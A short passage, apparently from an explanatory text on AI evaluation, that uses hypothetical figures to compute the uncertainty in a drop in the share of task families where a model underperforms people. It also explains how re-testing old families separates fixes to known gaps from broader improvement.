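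Suppose the model did worse than people on 60 of 200 families (30%) in the first year and on 40 of 200 new families (20%) in the second. The standard error of that 10-point fall is about 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 18 points. Repeating the first year's families in the second year would show how much of the improvement was specific to them. If the model did worse than people on only 10 of the old families, down from 60, but still did worse on 60 of the new ones, developers would have closed most of the known gaps without making gaps less common in new families.
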